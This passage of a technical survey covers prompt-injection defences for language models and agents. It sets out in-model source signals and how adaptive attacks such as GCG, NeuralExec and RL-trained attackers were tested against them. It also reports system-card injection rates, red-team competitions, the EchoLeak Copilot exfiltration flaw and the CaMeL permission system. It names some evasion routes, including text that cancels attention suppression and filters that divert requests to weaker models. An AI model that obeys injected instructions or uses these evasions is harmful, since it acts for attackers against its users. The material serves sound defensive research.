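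ASIDE performed poorly in a later test on a different kind of model. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with *ASIDE*, adapted the method to gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model that uses tools. The adapted model mostly failed to produce usable tool calls. It completed about 10% of AgentDojo tasks and almost none on three other agent benchmarks. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, was unchanged when the prompt contained only the question, but fell from 68.3% to 52.1% when five worked examples came first.

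The rotation cannot have directly caused that fall, because the researchers labelled the whole multiple-choice prompt as trusted, so nothing was rotated. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the cause was the fine-tuning, which updated the whole model on short, single-turn exchanges. The original tests of ASIDE were also single-turn and would have missed this damage.

### Augmented intermediate representations

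If a source mark fades as it passes through the layers, the model can apply it again at each one. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, do this with a separate table of learned vectors for every layer:

x′_ij = x_ij + S_j[k_i]

Here x_ij is the vector for token i as it enters layer j, k_i is the token's privilege level, and S_j is that layer's table. The method, AIR, adds one more vector after the last layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so three privilege levels require (32 + 1) × 3 × 4,096, or about 400,000, extra parameters, which is 0.005% of the model.

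The added vectors have to be large enough to affect the model, as the example with (30, 10) suggests. Qwen2.5-7B's internal vectors are much larger than those of the Llama models, and AIR worked poorly on Qwen2.5-7B until Kariyappa and Suh made the initial values of the added vectors five times as large.

Three base models were fine-tuned with delimiters, ISE or AIR, using either supervised training or the preference training from SecAlign. All three methods stopped nearly every fixed attack. The success rates of GCG, a white-box attack, differed much more between the methods, as the table shows.

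| Model and training | Delimiters | ISE | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, supervised | 38.0% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, preference | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised | 88.0% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, preference | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 77.0% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, preference | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

AIR had the lowest rate in every row, although its lead over ISE on Llama-3.1-8B with preference training was small. The training methods are harder to compare because GCG ran for 200 steps against the preference-trained models and 50 against the others. Reply quality generally did not fall much, and the largest drop was 4.2%, on Llama-3.1-8B with supervised training. All the tests were single-turn, and every GCG attack had the same target word.

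### Provenance-Aware Transformers

The designs so far leave the model to learn what a source mark implies for attention. The Provenance-Aware Transformer, from *Origin Is All You Need*, also changes the attention scores directly. It has three learned parts. The first two set the starting vector of token i:

x_i = E_tok[t_i] + α E_org[r_i]

where r_i is the token's origin (operator, assistant, user or external) and α is a learned scale that starts at 0.1. The next step in the model normalises the vector's length, so a small source vector would have little effect beside a large token vector. Raising α can restore the balance. With a token at (30, 10) and a source vector of (0, 2), an α of 10 gives (30, 30) instead of (30, 12).

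The third part is a table B of 16 numbers, one for each pair of origins, which the model adds to the attention score:

a_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d + B[r_i, r_j]

The vectors q_i and k_j, each of length d, are learned transformations of the tokens' internal vectors. Before the final stage of training, Zhang and colleagues set entries of B to a large negative number, −δ, wherever an assistant or user token attends to external text. The other entries start at zero.

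Subtracting δ from a score multiplies the token's share of attention, before the shares are rescaled to add up to 1, by e^−δ. Suppose a web page would normally receive 60% of an assistant token's attention. If δ were 5, a value chosen here for illustration, the page's share would fall to

0.6e⁻⁵ / (0.4 + 0.6e⁻⁵) ≈ 1%

Training has two stages. The first uses 105,000 ordinary examples to get the model used to the new parts, and the second uses 60,200 examples, of which 24,079 contain an injection. The researchers also trained a comparison model on the same data without the new parts. The table shows the success rates of fixed attacks on four sets of examples, of which only SEP resembles the training data.

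| Attack set | Llama-3-8B, undefended | Fine-tuning only | Full design | Mistral-7B, undefended | Fine-tuning only | Full design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | 32.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 43.5% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| PI-Attack | 21.3% | 2.3% | 0.03% | 43.6% | 17.8% | 0.03% |
| DataSentinel | 24.1% | 8.6% | 0% | 51.7% | 5.2% | 0% |
| Math-Tutor | 17.2% | 0.3% | 0% | 35.9% | 1.5% | 0% |

Fine-tuning alone accounted for most of the improvement, but the new parts clearly helped with unfamiliar attacks. In general instruction-following, a judge model chose the full design's replies over the undefended model's 48.8% of the time on Llama, 60.9% on Qwen2.5-7B and 42.7% on Mistral. A score of 50% means equal quality.

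Zhang and colleagues also set the attention table to zero in the finished Llama model while keeping the source vectors that label each token. Attack success on SEP rose to 72.0%, more than twice the undefended model's rate. This is direct evidence that labelling a token does not by itself make a model obey the label. It doesn't show that attention changes are essential, because the fine-tuned comparison model resisted these attacks without them.

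The researchers labelled the training examples in a way that may not work in practice. They inserted each injection into a document and labelled only the injected text as external, leaving the rest under the user's label. A real application can do this only if the attack has already been located. Otherwise it would have to label the whole page as external, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model would then suppress the legitimate text too. Their quality test used 805 general instructions, so it did not measure how well the model can summarise a page after being trained to disregard external text.

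### How adaptive the tests were

Zhang and colleagues report two white-box attacks on Llama-3-8B. NeuralExec, like GCG, uses gradients, but optimises text on both sides of the injected instruction.

| Attack | Undefended | Fine-tuning only | Full design |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 50.71% | 3.19% | 1.44% |
| NeuralExec | 48.44% | 19.69% | 1.56% |

The fall from 50.71% to 1.44% says little about the source signal, because fine-tuning alone produced 96% of it. The NeuralExec result is better evidence for the new parts. (The paper's text gives that attack's final rate as 0.87%, which disagrees with its table.)

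It is unclear whether the gradients passed through the defended model. The paper describes both attacks as "optimized against, and evaluated on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct", which is the name of the original model, but elsewhere it refers to optimisation against the target model with full knowledge of its weights. If the researchers optimised the strings on the original model and then tried them on the defended one, they tested only whether existing attacks transfer. Each string also had to work across many inputs, which is harder to achieve than tailoring a string to each input.

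Neither attack's objective targeted the source signal. Zhang and colleagues correctly argue that an attacker has no gradient that could change a token's origin, but the attacker only needs to change the model's output. In the attention formula, B is added to a score that depends on the text, so wording that raises this score by δ would cancel the suppression. Pandya and colleagues optimised attention to the injected instruction and broke SecAlign more often than GCG did. The same objective would be an obvious test here. Zhang and colleagues report no attacks using black-box search, reinforcement learning or human attackers.

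The other designs have had uneven testing:

| Design | White-box attack | Black-box adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| ISE | GCG, by Kariyappa and Suh | GPT-4o rewriting failed attacks |
| ASIDE | None found | None found |
| AIR | GCG, by its designers | None found |
| Provenance-Aware Transformer | GCG and NeuralExec, by its designers | None found |

When Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o refine attacks, 30 to 65% succeeded against models with ISE and 35 to 87% against models without it, depending on the training data. They describe ISE's robustness to adaptive attacks as limited. The only published adaptive attacks by a separate team on ISE, ASIDE, AIR or the Provenance-Aware Transformer appear to be Kariyappa and Suh's GCG tests of ISE, which they were comparing with their own method.

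Heads of Security, a related design, gives each attention head its own learned gates, which multiply the head's attention to trusted and untrusted text before the shares are rescaled. Shilov and colleagues gave it a more demanding test, attacking it with a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write injections. The highest attack success rates were 97% on undefended gpt-oss-20b, 85% with SecAlign's training and 10% with the gates. The 10% came from an attacker trained against the SecAlign version. The attacker trained against the gates reached only 3%, probably because it succeeded too rarely during training to learn much.

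Shilov and colleagues built their white-box attack by having GPT-5.6 Sol revise an existing attack over 50 rounds to defeat the gates. On AgentDojo, the revised attack succeeded in half of the test cases after about 6 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per case, compared with 2.2 to 2.3 × 10¹⁶ for the undefended and SecAlign models. The gates roughly tripled the computation needed for an attack but did not stop attacks from succeeding. The defence would have looked much stronger if the test had ended at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations.

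Besides the several kinds of attacker and computing budgets that any adaptive evaluation needs, a test of a source signal inside the model should meet these requirements:

- Gradients pass through the complete defended model, including its source vectors and attention changes, and the attacker's tokens keep their untrusted label throughout.
- The application labels the whole outside document as untrusted, not just the injected sentence.
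- At least one attack targets the signal itself, by drawing attention to untrusted tokens or by making their internal vectors resemble the user's. Role probes can measure the second effect.
- Automated attackers start from texts that already work on an easier model.
- The comparison includes a model with the same training but no source signal, and an intervention that changes only the labels.
- The results show how well the defended model reads untrusted documents, calls tools and holds longer conversations.

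### What a correct signal leaves exposed

Wu and colleagues tested mislabeling by giving data the user's vector in an ISE model whose training had included attacks. Simple injections succeeded 23.1% of the time, compared with 13.0% when the data had the correct vector and 16.3% for a model with the same training but no ISE. General reply quality hardly changed, so ordinary quality checks would not have revealed the mistake. An article that a user pastes into a chat would also get the user's vector instead of the one for data.

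Labels can also be lost when a model copies text. Suppose an agent reads a malicious page and writes a summary that repeats the page's instruction. Heads of Security treats the summary as trusted because it consists of the assistant's own tokens, and the Provenance-Aware Transformer lets later assistant tokens read it freely. If the agent saves the summary as a note, the application may load it in another session under a more trusted label. To prevent this, the application would have to record which sources influenced each piece of generated text, and none of these designs does so.

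Information can also cross the boundary inside the model. When a user token after the page attends to the page, the token's vector takes in some of the page's content but keeps the user's label. The Provenance-Aware Transformer is meant to limit this by suppressing attention from user tokens as well as assistant tokens. ISE, ASIDE and AIR do not restrict attention.

False facts contain no instructions, so separating instructions from data does not protect against them. Suppressing all outside text would hide true facts along with false ones.

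The label also does not record whether the user wants the agent to follow a document, as with the page of printer instructions. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge this limit for tasks such as installing a software package.

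## Override rates in deployed models and agents

Commercial assistants use safeguards outside the model to enforce control signals. The developer may scan web pages and emails for injected instructions, pass suspicious requests to a different model, block risky tool calls or ask the user to confirm them. An attack on the product tests the model and these safeguards together. If the attack fails, the model may have ignored the injected instructions because of their source, or it may have obeyed them before a safeguard intervened.

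### Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5.1

Developers publish the results of prompt-injection tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 covers coding, tool use, browsing and computer use, in which the model operates a desktop through its graphical interface. Most of the tests ran with and without extra safeguards. These included probes that check tool results for prompt injections before the model acts on them, and "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. Separate filters for dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests stayed on throughout.

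| Test | Scenarios | Attempts at each | How the attacker prepared | Success, injection safeguards off | Success, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 37 | 1 to 15 | Fixed attacks from public competitions | 0.1% after one attempt, 1.0% after 15 | None reported |
| Coding, first attacker | 40 | 200 | Trained on these scenarios against earlier models | 9.26%, 31 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 scenarios |
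| Coding, stronger attacker | 40 | 200 | Longer training on more varied attacks | 56.87%, 38 scenarios | 12.80%, 36 scenarios |
| Computer use | 14 | 200 | Optimised on these scenarios | 0.07%, 2 scenarios | 0.07%, 2 scenarios |
| Browsing | 110 | 10 | Attacks developed against Opus 4.7 | 2.64%, 10 scenarios | 0%, 0 scenarios |

In the last four rows, the percentage is the share of attempts that succeeded, and the count is the number of scenarios with at least one successful attempt. The safeguard was auto mode in the browsing test and the probes alone in the other tests.

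The coding and computer-use attackers came from Shade, a tool built by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic calls the threat model deliberately permissive, since a real attacker would rarely know the exact scenario or get 200 attempts unnoticed. But in the coding tests, Gray Swan trained the attacker against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged against Fable 5.1. An attacker trained on Fable 5.1 itself might do better.

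The stronger attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Claude Opus 5, compared with 2.68% for the weaker one. Opus 5 looked more robust than Fable 5.1 against the weaker attacker but less robust against the stronger one. How two models rank can therefore depend on the attacker, even when one company tests its own models on the same scenarios.

The probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate on Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, but the attacker still broke 36 scenarios, compared with 38 without the probes. The probes would stop most single attempts, but they made little difference to an attacker who could keep trying.

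Success rates also vary between settings, so a good result in one may not hold in another. VentureBeat reported that 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6, whose system card appeared in February 2026, all failed in a constrained coding environment. In a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Fable 5.1 shows the opposite pattern, with computer use far safer than coding.

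### When a filter passes the attack to another model

The cybersecurity filter on Fable 5.1 can pass a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which then answers it. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid replies, and attacks succeeded only on requests it answered. The same was true in the test with the stronger attacker, where Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The 57% success rate reported for Fable 5.1 therefore comes entirely from requests passed to Opus 4.8, where the rate was nearly 90%.

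The filter chose which requests to divert to Opus 4.8, so this does not show that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the same attacks. The diverted requests presumably looked more like cyberattacks, and some of them might have succeeded against Fable 5.1 too. To find out, Anthropic would have to run the same attacks with the diversion switched off.

In the browsing test, a filter designed to prevent misuse diverted about 16% of attempts to fallback models (Opus 4.8 and, for biology, Opus 5), and 21 of the 29 successful attacks were against these models. The filter had therefore given attackers access to a model they could often defeat. On the Gray Swan benchmark, where the attacks were weaker against the fallback models, diversion made no clear difference, with one successful attack in 1,653 diverted runs and four in 5,471 direct ones. Anthropic reports that it is working on how its classifiers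 interact.

Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names: Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Mythos, which is for approved organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the models released in November. An injection rate measured on Fable may not apply to Mythos, because these safeguards can change which model processes the attack.

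The 0% browsing result with auto mode does not establish that the override rate was also 0%. Auto mode can block a tool call after the model has decided to make it, and that attempt would still be an override under the definition used earlier for the password example. The final success rate combines such cases with those in which a probe caught the text or the model ignored it. Anthropic also curated the 110 scenarios instead of sampling them at random, so the result doesn't give a success rate for browsing in general. Anthropic's injection results do not include the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed with auto mode on, so they don't show how much the protection interferes with those tasks.

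### Other current models

Anthropic has since released models newer than Fable 5.1, including Claude Opus 5.5. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that it performed as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as more resistant to injection. But the card warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists text pasted into user messages among the behavioural differences that developers may need to handle. Pasted text carries the user tag no matter who wrote it, so a test that puts attacks only in tool results would miss problems with pasted text.

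Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that, among cheaper models, Claude Haiku 5.5 has become much better at ignoring such commands.

According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct injections that challenge the instruction hierarchy and 97.13% robust to indirect ones, failing about one indirect test in 35. These results do not cover the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The percentages alone do not show how many attempts the attacker had, whether the attacker learned from failures, or which filters were on.

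In the agent-swarm study by Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon resisted an adaptive attacker in 66% of scenarios, with external filters off and up to 320 attempts allowed. This is a much harsher test than a fixed benchmark. Subtracting this 66% from GPT-6 Sol's 97.13%, or comparing either figure with Fable 5.1's 0.07% in computer use, would not show which company's model defers more often.

The security company PromptArmor (not the defence of the same name discussed earlier) describes its *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmark uses long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and the attacks' goals include stealing data and installing ransomware. PromptArmor sells protection against these risks, so it has an interest in finding them, but a successful attack still shows that the model is not immune.

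Results for one model on one benchmark can change between editions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios and, on the Gray Swan benchmark, in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts. The later card for Fable 5.1 gives Opus 5 a rate of 4.8% on the same benchmark. Anthropic had by then added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the reported results, so the increase does not mean that Opus 5 had become less robust. In the later browsing test, attacks succeeded in 7 of 110 scenarios without injection safeguards and in none with auto mode.

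The same card compares Claude with other developers' models, but the systems tested were not equivalent. Gray Swan tested Claude with its usual misuse filters but without injection-specific safeguards. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested the other models through their public services, which may have had additional protection.

Gray Swan later found a mistake in the tests it had run for Anthropic's earlier cards. Some runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking because a default setting had changed. On the first coding test, thinking made little difference to Opus 5, but against the stronger attacker it cut the attack success rate on Claude Sonnet 5 from 40% to 19%. Anyone publishing a rate therefore needs to identify the settings as well as the model.

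### Public red-team competitions

In competitions, many people refine attacks on an agent for prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one held in March and April 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) describes a later one that covered tool use, coding and computer use. The human test by Nasr and colleagues had far fewer participants than the first competition and somewhat more than the second.

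| | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Nearly 2,000 | 464 |
| Models or agents attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | More than 60,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.3% | About 3.2% |

The similar success rates are partly a coincidence, because the competitions defined success differently. The first counted a wide range of policy violations. The second counted only indirect injections in which the agent also hid the attack from the user in its final reply.

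Every model in the second competition was vulnerable. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025. Participants wrote their own attacks, so the gap reflects how much effort they put into attacking each model as well as the models' robustness. Both studies found that more capable models were not reliably harder to attack.

A low override rate per attempt gave little protection against repeated attempts. In the first competition, nearly all the agents violated their policies on most of the target behaviours within 10 to 100 queries. Attacks also transferred widely between models and tasks. In the second competition, some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families, so an attacker could develop text on one company's agent and use it against another's.

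Attacks that work on one model do not always work on another. Gray Swan built its benchmark from attacks used in its competitions, removing duplicates and keeping 1,804 that worked well across models. Anthropic notes that models attacked in the competitions usually do worse on the benchmark than other models, because participants tailored many attacks to them. Its card therefore leaves those models out. This makes the comparison fairer, but the benchmark then measures how well old attacks transfer to a new model. The new model's rate could rise once people attack it directly.

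### Continuous attacks on browsing agents

A browsing agent meets new text on every page, so developers now attack their own products automatically and update them between model releases. OpenAI described its process for Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, in *Continuously Hardening ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025). It trains a language model to attack the agent through reinforcement learning:

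1. The attacking model proposes an injection, such as text for an email the agent will read.
2. A simulator runs the agent on it and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacking model studies the record, revises the injection and tries again before submitting a final version.
4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent against the successful attacks and uses the records to improve other safeguards.

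In OpenAI's example, the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led it to send the user's resignation to their chief executive instead. After an update, the agent recognised the injection and warned the user. OpenAI's attacker can see the agent's reasoning, which outsiders usually cannot, and this should help it find weaknesses before they do. Even so, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

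Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini* describes a set of adaptive attacks that runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025) explains that Google tests the browser's agent by generating malicious websites in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Security researchers write the initial attacks, and language models produce variations. Google prioritizes attacks that could reach many people, such as those in advertisements and social media posts, and attacks that could cause lasting harm, such as stolen credentials and unwanted payments. Chrome's automatic updates then deliver fixes to users.

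In *Mitigating the Risk of Prompt Injections in Browser Use* (2025), Anthropic described using reinforcement learning to reward Claude for recognising and refusing injections in simulated web pages. An internal attacker with 100 attempts per scenario succeeded about 1% of the time against Opus 4.5 with the company's new safeguards. For the later browsing test on Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept all 110 environments out of training so the model could not pass by remembering them.

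These programmes can find and repair weaknesses quickly, but the number of attacks found in each round is not an override rate. Both the attacker and the agent change between rounds, so a fall in that number could mean the agent has improved or the attacker has run out of new attacks to try. To measure progress, the developer must run the same attacker, with the same budget, against the old and new versions of the agent, and then try a new attacker on both.

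### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails, files and chats. Researchers at the security company Aim Labs disclosed it in June 2025. They showed that an outsider could email an employee text that Copilot might later retrieve while answering an unrelated question from the employee. Copilot could then follow the attacker's text and send internal information outside the company. Cross notes that the employee did not have to do anything with the email.

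The attack got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions, the model acted on the text, and the restrictions on outgoing links and images failed to stop data from leaving. An attacker could have obtained anything in Copilot's context when it answered. Microsoft rated the vulnerability critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. It fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything, and it reported no evidence that any customer had been affected.

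EchoLeak shows that a commercial assistant could treat an outsider's email as instructions, with potentially serious consequences. It gives no override rate because the researchers were looking for one working attack and did not set out to measure how often such emails succeed. Fixing the vulnerability also may not change how the model treats the email, since blocking the route by which data leaves would prevent the same theft even if the model still obeyed the email.

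### Enforcing permissions outside the model

Many security researchers respond to cases like EchoLeak by arguing that an application should assume the model may obey an attacker and use ordinary software to limit what happens next, rather than depend on the model's deference. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) built one such system, CaMeL, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

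Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting, and an attacker has edited the meeting notes. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. A "privileged" model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: find the notes, extract Bob's address and the document's name, fetch the document and send it.
2. A separate interpreter runs the program. The privileged model never reads the notes.
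3. A "quarantined" model reads the notes and extracts the address and the document's name. It cannot call tools.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it, and keeps these records as the program combines values.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the records against a security policy. If the policy does not allow the call, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

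The attacker's text cannot add a step that deletes files, because the program fixes which tools the agent may call. It could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The policy guards against this by checking whether the person at that address has permission to read the document. Without this check, the program would have sent the document to the attacker.

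The guarantee holds however persuasive the injected text is, provided the user's request is trustworthy, the interpreter works correctly and the policy covers the relevant harm. Probes and classifiers provide no such guarantee, because an attacker may find text that they misclassify. Chrome's agent uses a partial version of the same separation. A second model checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal, and it receives information about the action but not the raw web page. That makes it harder to attack directly, although its judgement is still learned and could be wrong.

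In its revised evaluation, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. Someone also has to write and maintain its policies, and users who receive too many approval requests may start accepting them without reading. Tasks whose steps are in an outside document are especially hard for CaMeL. If a user asks the agent to set up a printer by following a web page, the privileged model cannot plan the steps because it is not allowed to read the page.

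CaMeL also doesn't protect against false information in an answer. Text on a page could make the quarantined model write a misleading summary, which the user may receive without any forbidden tool call. An attacker could also cause the quarantined model to choose the wrong document from among those Bob is allowed to read.

A low rate of harm in such a system reveals little about whether its models defer to control signals. For attacks that need a tool call to cause harm,

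harm rate = o × g

where o is the share of attacks that the model obeys and g is the share of those that get past the outside checks. A model that obeys 40% of attacks behind checks that let through 1% has a harm rate of 0.4%. So does a model that obeys 1% behind checks that let through 40%. If the checks stop everything, the harm rate is zero whatever the model does. CaMeL's privileged model adds a further complication. It never sees the untrusted text, so it never faces the conflict, and its good behaviour is not evidence of deference.

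For the user, preventing the harm may be enough. Whether the model itself resists the attacker matters when a developer moves it to an application with weaker checks, or uses it for summaries that no permission system can verify. An evaluation can measure both by recording what the model tries to do before the outside checks act, and then what actually happens. It should include the quarantined model's answers as well as tool calls, since that model can follow the attacker without having tools to misuse.
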